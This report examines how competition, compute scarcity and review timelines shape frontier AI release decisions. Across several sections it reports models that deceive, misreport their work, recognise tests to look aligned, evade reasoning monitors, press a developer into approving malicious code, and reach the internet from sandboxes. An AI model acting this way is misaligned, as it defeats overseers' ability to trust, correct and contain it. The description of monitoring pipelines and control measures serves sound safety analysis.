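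In this model, unlike in the simpler game, the danger depends on how close the race is and how much the teams know. Extra competitors can increase the danger by narrowing the gap between the best two teams, and risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to be able to check developers' claims, because publishing an AI model's capability scores lets competitors see how close they are. Publishing the precautions taken with it need not reveal this.

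In 2026, many businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer that fell behind could try again within weeks, so the market was not a race with a single winner. That description better fits the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, if the first company to achieve it would gain a lead that nobody could close.

Later work has tested how much these conclusions depend on their assumptions. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect of regulation depends on how long the race takes to win. When a developer can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation can help. When winning takes a long time, enforcing caution leaves society worse off under some conditions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) modelled developers who divide their spending between safety and performance.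 Subsidising a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually made everyone safer, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more safety-conscious often made everyone less safe.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. A small change makes the two-developer game a trust dilemma too. Suppose both developers lose 4 if either releases early. Each still gets 10 if both wait, but a developer that releases alone now gets only 9, so one that expects its rival to wait will also wait. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, because it gets 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Being able to verify that the rival is waiting could therefore be enough to change the outcome, whereas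 in the original game releasing would still give a higher payoff.

### Do developers also compete on safety?

Amodei accepts that competition can lower standards, but he argues that it can also raise them, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice that attracts talented people and sometimes customers, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. Other developers can also adopt safety techniques the company publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He distinguishes this from racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

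To represent this in the two-developer game, let B be the value of the recruits and customers who leave a developer that releases early for one that waits. Releasing alone is now worth 13 − B, and waiting alone is worth 5 + B. If B is above 3, waiting is better whatever the other developer does, even though no one moves when both wait. The argument is therefore coherent, but how large B is remains an open question.

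Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His account is first-hand, but he has a strong interest in the conclusion and doesn't name the companies or the practices. One public case is embedded evaluators, which OpenAI announced it would pilot after Anthropic had committed to them. That fits the theory, but OpenAI also had its own reasons after its models broke into Hugging Face.

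Such pressure seems more likely to spread cheap practices than to make companies wait. Giving a few evaluators desks and access costs a large developer very little, so even a small B could justify it. A long delay can cost a good deal of revenue, and the card data suggest that consumers choose mainly on price and quality. Anthropic's record is consistent with this. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the first version of the company's safety framework, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this commitment with published goals that the company grades itself against.

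Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. For the strategy to be worthwhile, the benefit from better practices has to outweigh that acceleration. He thinks it has, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. There is some reason for doubt, since in the subsidy model, backing a developer only a little more careful than its rivals can make everyone less safe.

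Rivals may also copy a practice without copying what made it useful. Karpf expects this to happen with embedded evaluators. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to be checking. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the government requires bank supervision, and Karpf doubts that embedding evaluators can work without that backing.

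## How does scarce computing power affect release dates?

Scarce computing power gives developers reasons both to hurry and to wait. They pay for their chips whether or not the chips earn anything, so an early release helps cover their cost. But a popular model takes many chips to serve, and a developer without enough of them must delay the model, limit who can use it, or take chips away from research. It can also release another model that does the same work with fewer chips, so a shortage sometimes leads to more releases.

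### How developers divide their chips

A developer uses its chips for training, research, serving customers, and safety testing and monitoring. An hour that a chip spends on one of these isn't available for the others, so a successful launch can delay the next model. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, with 70 on training and research and 30 on serving customers. If a launch doubles customer demand and the company meets all of it, only 40 units remain for training and research. Work that would have taken four months would then take seven.

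The best current evidence on how developers split computing power between R&D and serving customers comes from Anthropic's IPO filing. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's estimates for earlier periods also cover two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

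| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their own listing documents, while Anthropic's come from press reports. Epoch calculated Anthropic's serving cost from a reported profit margin by assuming that everything the company spent on delivering its service was compute. The apparent fall in the share spent on customers, from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in 2026, may therefore reflect only a difference in accounting. Epoch's figures also don't separate safety work from the rest of R&D.

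Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

When a developer holds back a finished model, most of its R&D can continue. The company can't recover what it spent on the final training run, but it can use the chips that would have served customers to develop the next model. A delayed release could therefore slightly speed up the development of new capabilities.

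However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developers may not control this capacity and so may be unable to use it for research.

Outsiders would know more if developers regularly published how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting this, along with how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own numbers and said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on pacing. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them more useful as evidence.

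### What monitoring takes from the total

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. The system works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning it wrote down and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. A workload that often triggers the later stages presumably takes more compute to monitor.

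The 20% for monitoring is added to the compute used for the work, so it makes up one-sixth of the total rather than one-fifth. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and monitors everything it runs. If *w* units do the work, monitoring takes 0.2*w*, so *w* + 0.2*w* = 100. That leaves 83.3 units for the work and 16.7 for monitoring. A job that would take 30 days with all 100 units now takes 36. To finish it in 30 days, the developer would need 120 units.

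The delay is smaller if only part of the work needs monitoring. If half does, monitoring adds 10% to the total instead of 20%, and the same job takes 33 days. OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. An OpenAI spokesperson said the 20% figure reflected internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it should not be added to the cost of serving ChatGPT's customers.

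Testing a model's safeguards before launch can take little compute compared with a developer's total R&D. OpenAI's automated search for ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. In its study of training runs, Epoch assumes that a newer type of chip costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At $3 an hour, the search would cost about $2.1 million, less than 0.05% of the $5 billion that Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. A chip shortage is therefore a poor reason to end such a search early, although staff still need time to fix whatever it finds.

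A developer also has to decide which work goes first. While many Astra workloads were on hold in August, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to its new secure environments.

### Why expensive chips favour an early release

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, roughly $100 million a day, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

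Much of Anthropic's future spending is already fixed. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, including around $448 billion before the end of 2030. Its customers have committed to much less. Anthropic described its revenue as "primarily consumption-based" and said that long-term contracts don't cover much of it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its spending commitments would put heavy pressure on its profit margins if demand slowed.

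AI chips can also lose much of their value within a few years. If a chip has a useful life of four years, a six-week delay uses up about 3% of it. But that time is wasted only if the chip sits idle, and a developer can often use chips reserved for a delayed model to do research instead. Ageing chips are therefore a reason to release early only if the developer can't move them to other work or needs the cash from sales.

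Anthropic needs cash to pay bills of $100 million a day, but it still earns money from older models while it delays a new one. It can probably also borrow or raise money to cover a short delay. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute.

### What a six-week delay costs

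Falling prices are another reason to release models quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

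If the cost falls at a steady rate to 1/13 of its level each year, it halves about every 3.2 months (ln 2 / ln 13 = 0.27 years). In six weeks, or about 0.115 years, it falls by about 26% (1/13^0.115 = 0.74). If the cheapest way to do a batch of work costs $100 when a developer finishes its model, it will cost about $74 six weeks later.

Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, which is when a frontier developer would be deciding whether to wait.

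| Age of the performance level | Fall in cost per year | Time to halve | Fall over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 75-fold | 1.9 months | 39% |
| Average | 13-fold | 3.2 months | 26% |
| Two years old | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months | 16% |

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the average fall at about 30-fold over the past year, which would mean 32% in six weeks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, or 17% to 23% in six weeks.

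The 26% figure is a rough guide to how much pricing power a developer loses, meaning its ability to charge more than the going rate for what its model can do. Revenue won't necessarily fall by 26%, because customers usually buy more as prices fall. The estimate follows the cheapest model at each benchmark score, whereas a business may pay extra for one that is more reliable on long tasks. Better technology may not explain all of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, suggested that investors are partly subsidising low prices by covering AI companies' losses.

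A new frontier model may also initially have no rival at its level to undercut its price. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. A developer that waits while its rivals catch up may lose that premium altogether. If no rival is close, waiting may only postpone it.

The loss from a delay also depends on when the next model arrives. Suppose a model would normally be sold as the company's best product for 12 weeks until its successor replaces it. If the successor's release date is fixed, a six-week delay halves that time. If the successor is also delayed by six weeks, the model still gets its 12 weeks, though possibly at lower prices.

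### When there aren't enough chips to serve a model

A developer may finish a model without having enough computing capacity to offer it to everyone. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it first gave access to a limited number of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get the model in the following days. OpenAI did this to gain time to expand its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A limited first release can look like a safety measure even when a chip shortage is part of the reason.

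The extra few days weren't enough, and on 10 September OpenAI stopped accepting new sign-ups and upgrades to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Existing subscribers kept their access, and cheaper plans stayed open, as did the API that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, called demand for Astra "unprecedented" and said that the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems.

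The Pro plan's price helps explain why OpenAI restricted it. Pro subscribers got 20 times as much usage as Plus subscribers. If Plus still cost $20 a month, as it did in 2023, Pro subscribers paid only ten times as much. A Pro subscriber who used the full allowance would then bring in half as much money per unit of usage as a Plus subscriber who did the same. Astra could also use up allowances faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same number of subscribers could put more load on the system.

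OpenAI halted new Plus sign-ups in November 2023, after its first developer conference set off a surge in demand. Its available compute, measured by power draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI has arranged for about 26 gigawatts more through deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, with the first due in the second half of 2026.

More chips may not end the shortage, because demand is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Revenue is a different measure from tokens, but it also points to strong demand. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised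 revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

The location of the chips can also matter. Astra had no EU data zone, which was a second limit for European buyers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*). A customer that must keep its data within the EU might have to wait even if OpenAI had spare capacity elsewhere.

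In Astra's case, the shortage delayed wider access by only a few days and then led to rationing. One launch isn't much evidence, but rationing makes commercial sense because it lets a developer start earning money from a finished model and keep customers who might otherwise switch to a rival.

### How another release can save chips

A developer can also relieve a shortage by releasing a more efficient model. If a new model needs 60 units of compute for work that took its predecessor 100, each customer who switches frees 40% of the compute they were using. Anthropic claimed a saving of about this size for Claude Opus 5.5, although a model can cost customers less without using fewer chips.

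OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 12 days after it halted Pro sign-ups. Moving customers from Astra to these models could have eased the strain on its computing power. But price competition explains the launch equally well, and the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

The relief may also be brief. CatalystNeuro argues that people spend more on AI as it gets cheaper, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. A 40% saving disappears once usage grows by two-thirds. If usage grew as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue did in early 2026, the saving would be gone in a little over three months. It could happen sooner, because usage grows faster than revenue when prices are falling. The developer would then need more chips or another efficient model, so a continuing shortage could produce frequent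 releases.

A limit on the number of launches could keep customers on older models that need more chips for the same work, leaving fewer chips for monitoring and safety testing. A limit that applied only to more capable models would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which launches counted, and a cheaper model such as Opus 5.5 can also be more capable.

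## How long does a safety review take, and what happens when time runs short?

Safety reviews have no standard length. Four weeks passed between OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and the model's release. One outside group had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Reviews of a developer's whole safety argument take longer, and some appear months after the models they cover go on sale. More time would let testers search further and developers check their fixes, but it wouldn't solve the hardest problems, such as models that behave well because they recognise a test.

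### The steps and their order

A review usually begins with tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, because a low score may only mean that they prompted it poorly. METR lists this practice as a common feature of developers' safety policies.

The first results of a safety review can come quickly. OpenAI needed only a few days of testing, plus expert opinion, before it warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating within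 another four weeks.

To test alignment, staff give the model simulated jobs and check whether it stays within its permissions and reports honestly on its work. Other staff attack the safeguards, including the classifiers (smaller models that detect and block dangerous requests). Outside evaluators, which can include government agencies for the most capable models, may repeat some of this work or add their own tests.

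All of this can happen at the same time once a nearly finished version of the model exists, but the steps that follow have to happen in order. The developer can't fix a weakness until someone has found it, and then has to test the repaired version, since a fix can fail or cause a new problem. The leadership can make an informed decision only after that second round of testing. The published account of the tests, usually called a system card, also has to describe the version that customers will get.

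A hypothetical example shows why this order matters. Suppose capability tests, alignment tests and outside evaluation take two weeks each, and attacks on the safeguards take three. Run one after another, they would take nine weeks, but run at the same time, they would take three. If a fix takes a week and the retest another week, the developer can decide after five weeks. If the retest finds a new problem, a second fix and retest bring the total to seven. Hiring more testers might shorten the first three weeks, but it would do little to speed up the rounds of fixing and retesting, so these are the easiest part to cut short when a launch date is already set.

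In 2026, up to mid-August, the median gap between OpenAI's launches was less than five weeks. A developer on that schedule with a five-week review would have to start reviewing each model before releasing the previous one. That is possible with separate teams, but much harder if the same few specialists have to examine both models.

### How long reviews have taken

Developers rarely publish when a review starts and ends, so most available figures cover only part of the process. METR's figures are the most detailed. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's largest models, for ten business days. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed four-week window. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security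 systems.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written safety arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model or subject | What the time covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's first warning to release | 27 days |
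| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Limited preview to general release | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR's access for testing before release | 10 business days |
| Anthropic's monitoring and security (2026) | Attacks by one METR staff member | 3 weeks |
| Agents inside four developers (2026) | METR's assessment window | 4 weeks |
| The same assessment | End of the window to publication | 9 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Release to METR's published review | 35 days |
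| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Release to METR's published review | 84 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Release to METR's published review | 159 days |

These figures don't measure the same thing, and a long interval doesn't necessarily mean a thorough review. The 159 days for Opus 4 include time Anthropic spent writing the report that METR examined. But the figures show that detailed outside reviews have tended to arrive too late to affect a release. In the nine weeks between the end of METR's four-company assessment and its publication, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

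### New versions and short windows

Test results apply to one version of a model in one setting, so they may no longer hold if the developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under European and Californian law, applies mainly to models it has released. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if later training changes the model's capabilities or new connections raise the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs an update. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI has five or six launches in six months, so the requirement to respond to changes matters much more than the six-month deadline.

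Developers can save time by reviewing only how a new version differs from an old one. If only the price and speed differ, repeating a few tests may be enough. This approach is riskier after more reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behaviour in ways you couldn't tell from its version number. GPT-6.1 Astra was numbered as a small update to GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse on honesty.

Outside testers feel the pressure most, because they start late and depend on the developer for access. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on what it called a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects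 lasting several weeks, but could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR wrote that a more confident judgement would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

By September, METR was getting more of that information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks how well its models do AI research. This material made up most of the evidence, and METR supplemented it with the ten days of testing. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

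Complaints about rushed tests predate the 2026 releases. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week before the launch that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but said the launch had been stressful for its staff. OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes a much longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers worked with successive snapshots of an unfinished model. Months of testing early versions can help find problems, but it doesn't replace time spent testing the final one.

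In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that had taken months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient, partly automated testing. Automation can explain much of the reduction, because a computer can run thousands of attacks overnight, but people still have to interpret the results.

Since then, reviewers' access to information and the consequences of a bad result have changed more than the time allowed for review. Ten business days is still short, but METR now sees private evidence, OpenAI has begun a pilot with embedded evaluators, and in September 2026 a poor result stopped a flagship release altogether.

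### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. Many tests look artificial because the files are too tidy or the temptation to break a rule is too convenient. A model that notices this may behave well during the test, whether or not it has anything like a plan to deceive. This problem is especially serious for alignment tests. In a capability test, a model could hide an ability it has, but it can't fake one it lacks, such as the ability to find a software flaw.

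METR worried in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized when it was being tested, weakening Anthropic's alignment assessment of the model. Anthropic lists this as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026) and accepts that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard safety review results can be to interpret. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware that they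 were being evaluated. Either would produce the same good scores, but only better training would give much reassurance about how the models will behave in use.

A model can also believe it is in a test when it isn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that treats everything as an exercise could do real damage, so simply making it more suspicious of its surroundings isn't a solution.

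### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. The new model would have powered ChatGPT and Codex and handled more demanding tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this to Reuters.

In the tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive, and it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. These failings are worse in a model meant to work with less supervision, because if it does something without permission and leaves that out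 of its report, the user may never find out.

OpenAI said it would work on making its next models safer, rather than announcing a longer review or a later date for GPT-6.1. This suggests the company thought a few weeks of patching would not fix the problem, or at least that a new model was a better use of the time.

The decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an obvious occasion to promote a new flagship, so it is good evidence that a safety result can override a commercial date. But OpenAI gave up less than it might have. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still selling faster than OpenAI could supply it, and the company had released two cheaper models six days earlier. A developer with an ageing product and a stronger rival would have faced a harder choice.

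OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, but they may not protect people who use the model elsewhere.

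The comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how far GPT-6.2 had improved on the cancelled model. Skipping a version seems to have got OpenAI roughly back to its earlier standard, but GPT-6.2 still had a weakness in honest reporting, one of the reasons for the cancellation. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Some of the improvement in its behaviour could therefore be a response to being tested.

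### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November OpenAI published the rules it now applies as a model moves from research to staff use and then to customers. Before each move, the model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections | What OpenAI tests before the stage begins |
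|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments | Containment and monitoring | The containment, which OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Alignment, and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour |
| External deployment | Products for the public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

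OpenAI puts containment first because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research. Models at that stage haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Each frontier training job now runs in a restricted environment on a virtual machine, and a further barrier cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

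An incident on 20 September led OpenAI to strengthen these barriers. An agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a faulty setting in the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. Jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When staff order a stop themselves, a central system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, but a person who isn't sure what an alert means can still take hours to give the order.

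Moving a model from research to staff use deserves as much attention as launching it publicly, because a model working inside OpenAI's own systems could weaken the company's ability to contain it. Before staff get access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier Codex work to see how the model tends to behave. It also applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

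Staff use then supplies evidence for the next review. Before a release, OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitoring raised during internal deployment. This partly addresses the problem of models recognizing tests, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect one. But the evidence takes time to accumulate. A week of staff use may reveal common faults but is unlikely to reveal those that appear only in rare circumstances.

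OpenAI wants the documents behind these decisions to develop into safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". A safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than list passed tests and leave the reader to work out whether they were the right ones. OpenAI published its first guidelines on 28 September, the same day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke. They cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and incident investigations.

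In the Japanese account, the rules set conditions for proceeding but no minimum number of days. This is sensible in principle, since a developer could easily wait out a fixed period without learning anything. But it also means the main protection against a rushed review is the willingness of OpenAI's own people to say no.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic instead publishes a periodic report on the risks from all its models. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

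In the report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. A model might be badly misaligned only in certain situations, but Anthropic expects little harm from that too. Finally, it expects its monitoring and other controls to prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

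Anthropic thinks the controls are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has unknown misalignment that affects everything it does. A great deal therefore depends on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests, which are less informative if the models recognise them.

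METR's assessment came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models.

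They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The full version, which METR could read but the public could not, contained examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. These criticisms are consistent with agreeing with the rating, because a risk can be low even when the methods for detecting it are inadequate.

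Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The review appeared 67 days after the report. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A year earlier, in October 2025, METR had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities when it accepted that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. The argument was reasonable both times, but it won't hold indefinitely. Each more capable model weakens it, so the other parts of the safety argument have to improve fast enough to replace it.

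### What more weeks would buy

The search for past incidents is the clearest case where more time helps. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, it wanted to disclose them quickly, so it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. It reported three incidents on 30 July. But the search had missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Six weeks after its first announcement, Anthropic had a much better basis for its count.

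Testers also find more weaknesses in safeguards when they have more time. METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. A developer that learns of such weaknesses a day before launch can do little about them. New findings probably slow once the easier weaknesses have been found, but a review ends too soon if testers are still finding serious problems at a steady rate.

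More alignment testing is less certain to help. If a developer gives a model 30,000 realistic tasks and sees no serious misbehaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. Doubling the tests and still seeing no serious misbehaviour lowers the limit to about 1 in 20,000. That is useful, but a model that performs a million tasks a day could still misbehave 50 times a day.

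Now suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of the original tests then reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, another month of the same testing adds no information. The developer doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so it can't correct the limit. It needs tests that models can't tell from real work, or ways of examining a model's internal activity that don't depend on the model behaving well.

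Tests that have become too easy are also a problem of method. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between strong models. Anthropic's February report had a similar weakness. Its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk through automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Three more weeks with the same tests and survey would have changed little. Harder tests take months to build, but a developer can build them before the next model exists, so they needn't delay a release if the work starts early enough.

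Other gaps come from what reviewers can see or how often they look. METR's October review of misalignment used one document, while its November assessment of Anthropic's research drew on extensive private data. More time with that one document would not have made up the difference. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. A longer review before launch might have caught it, but only if someone had thought to test for it. Regular checks on released models would have given the company many more chances to find it.

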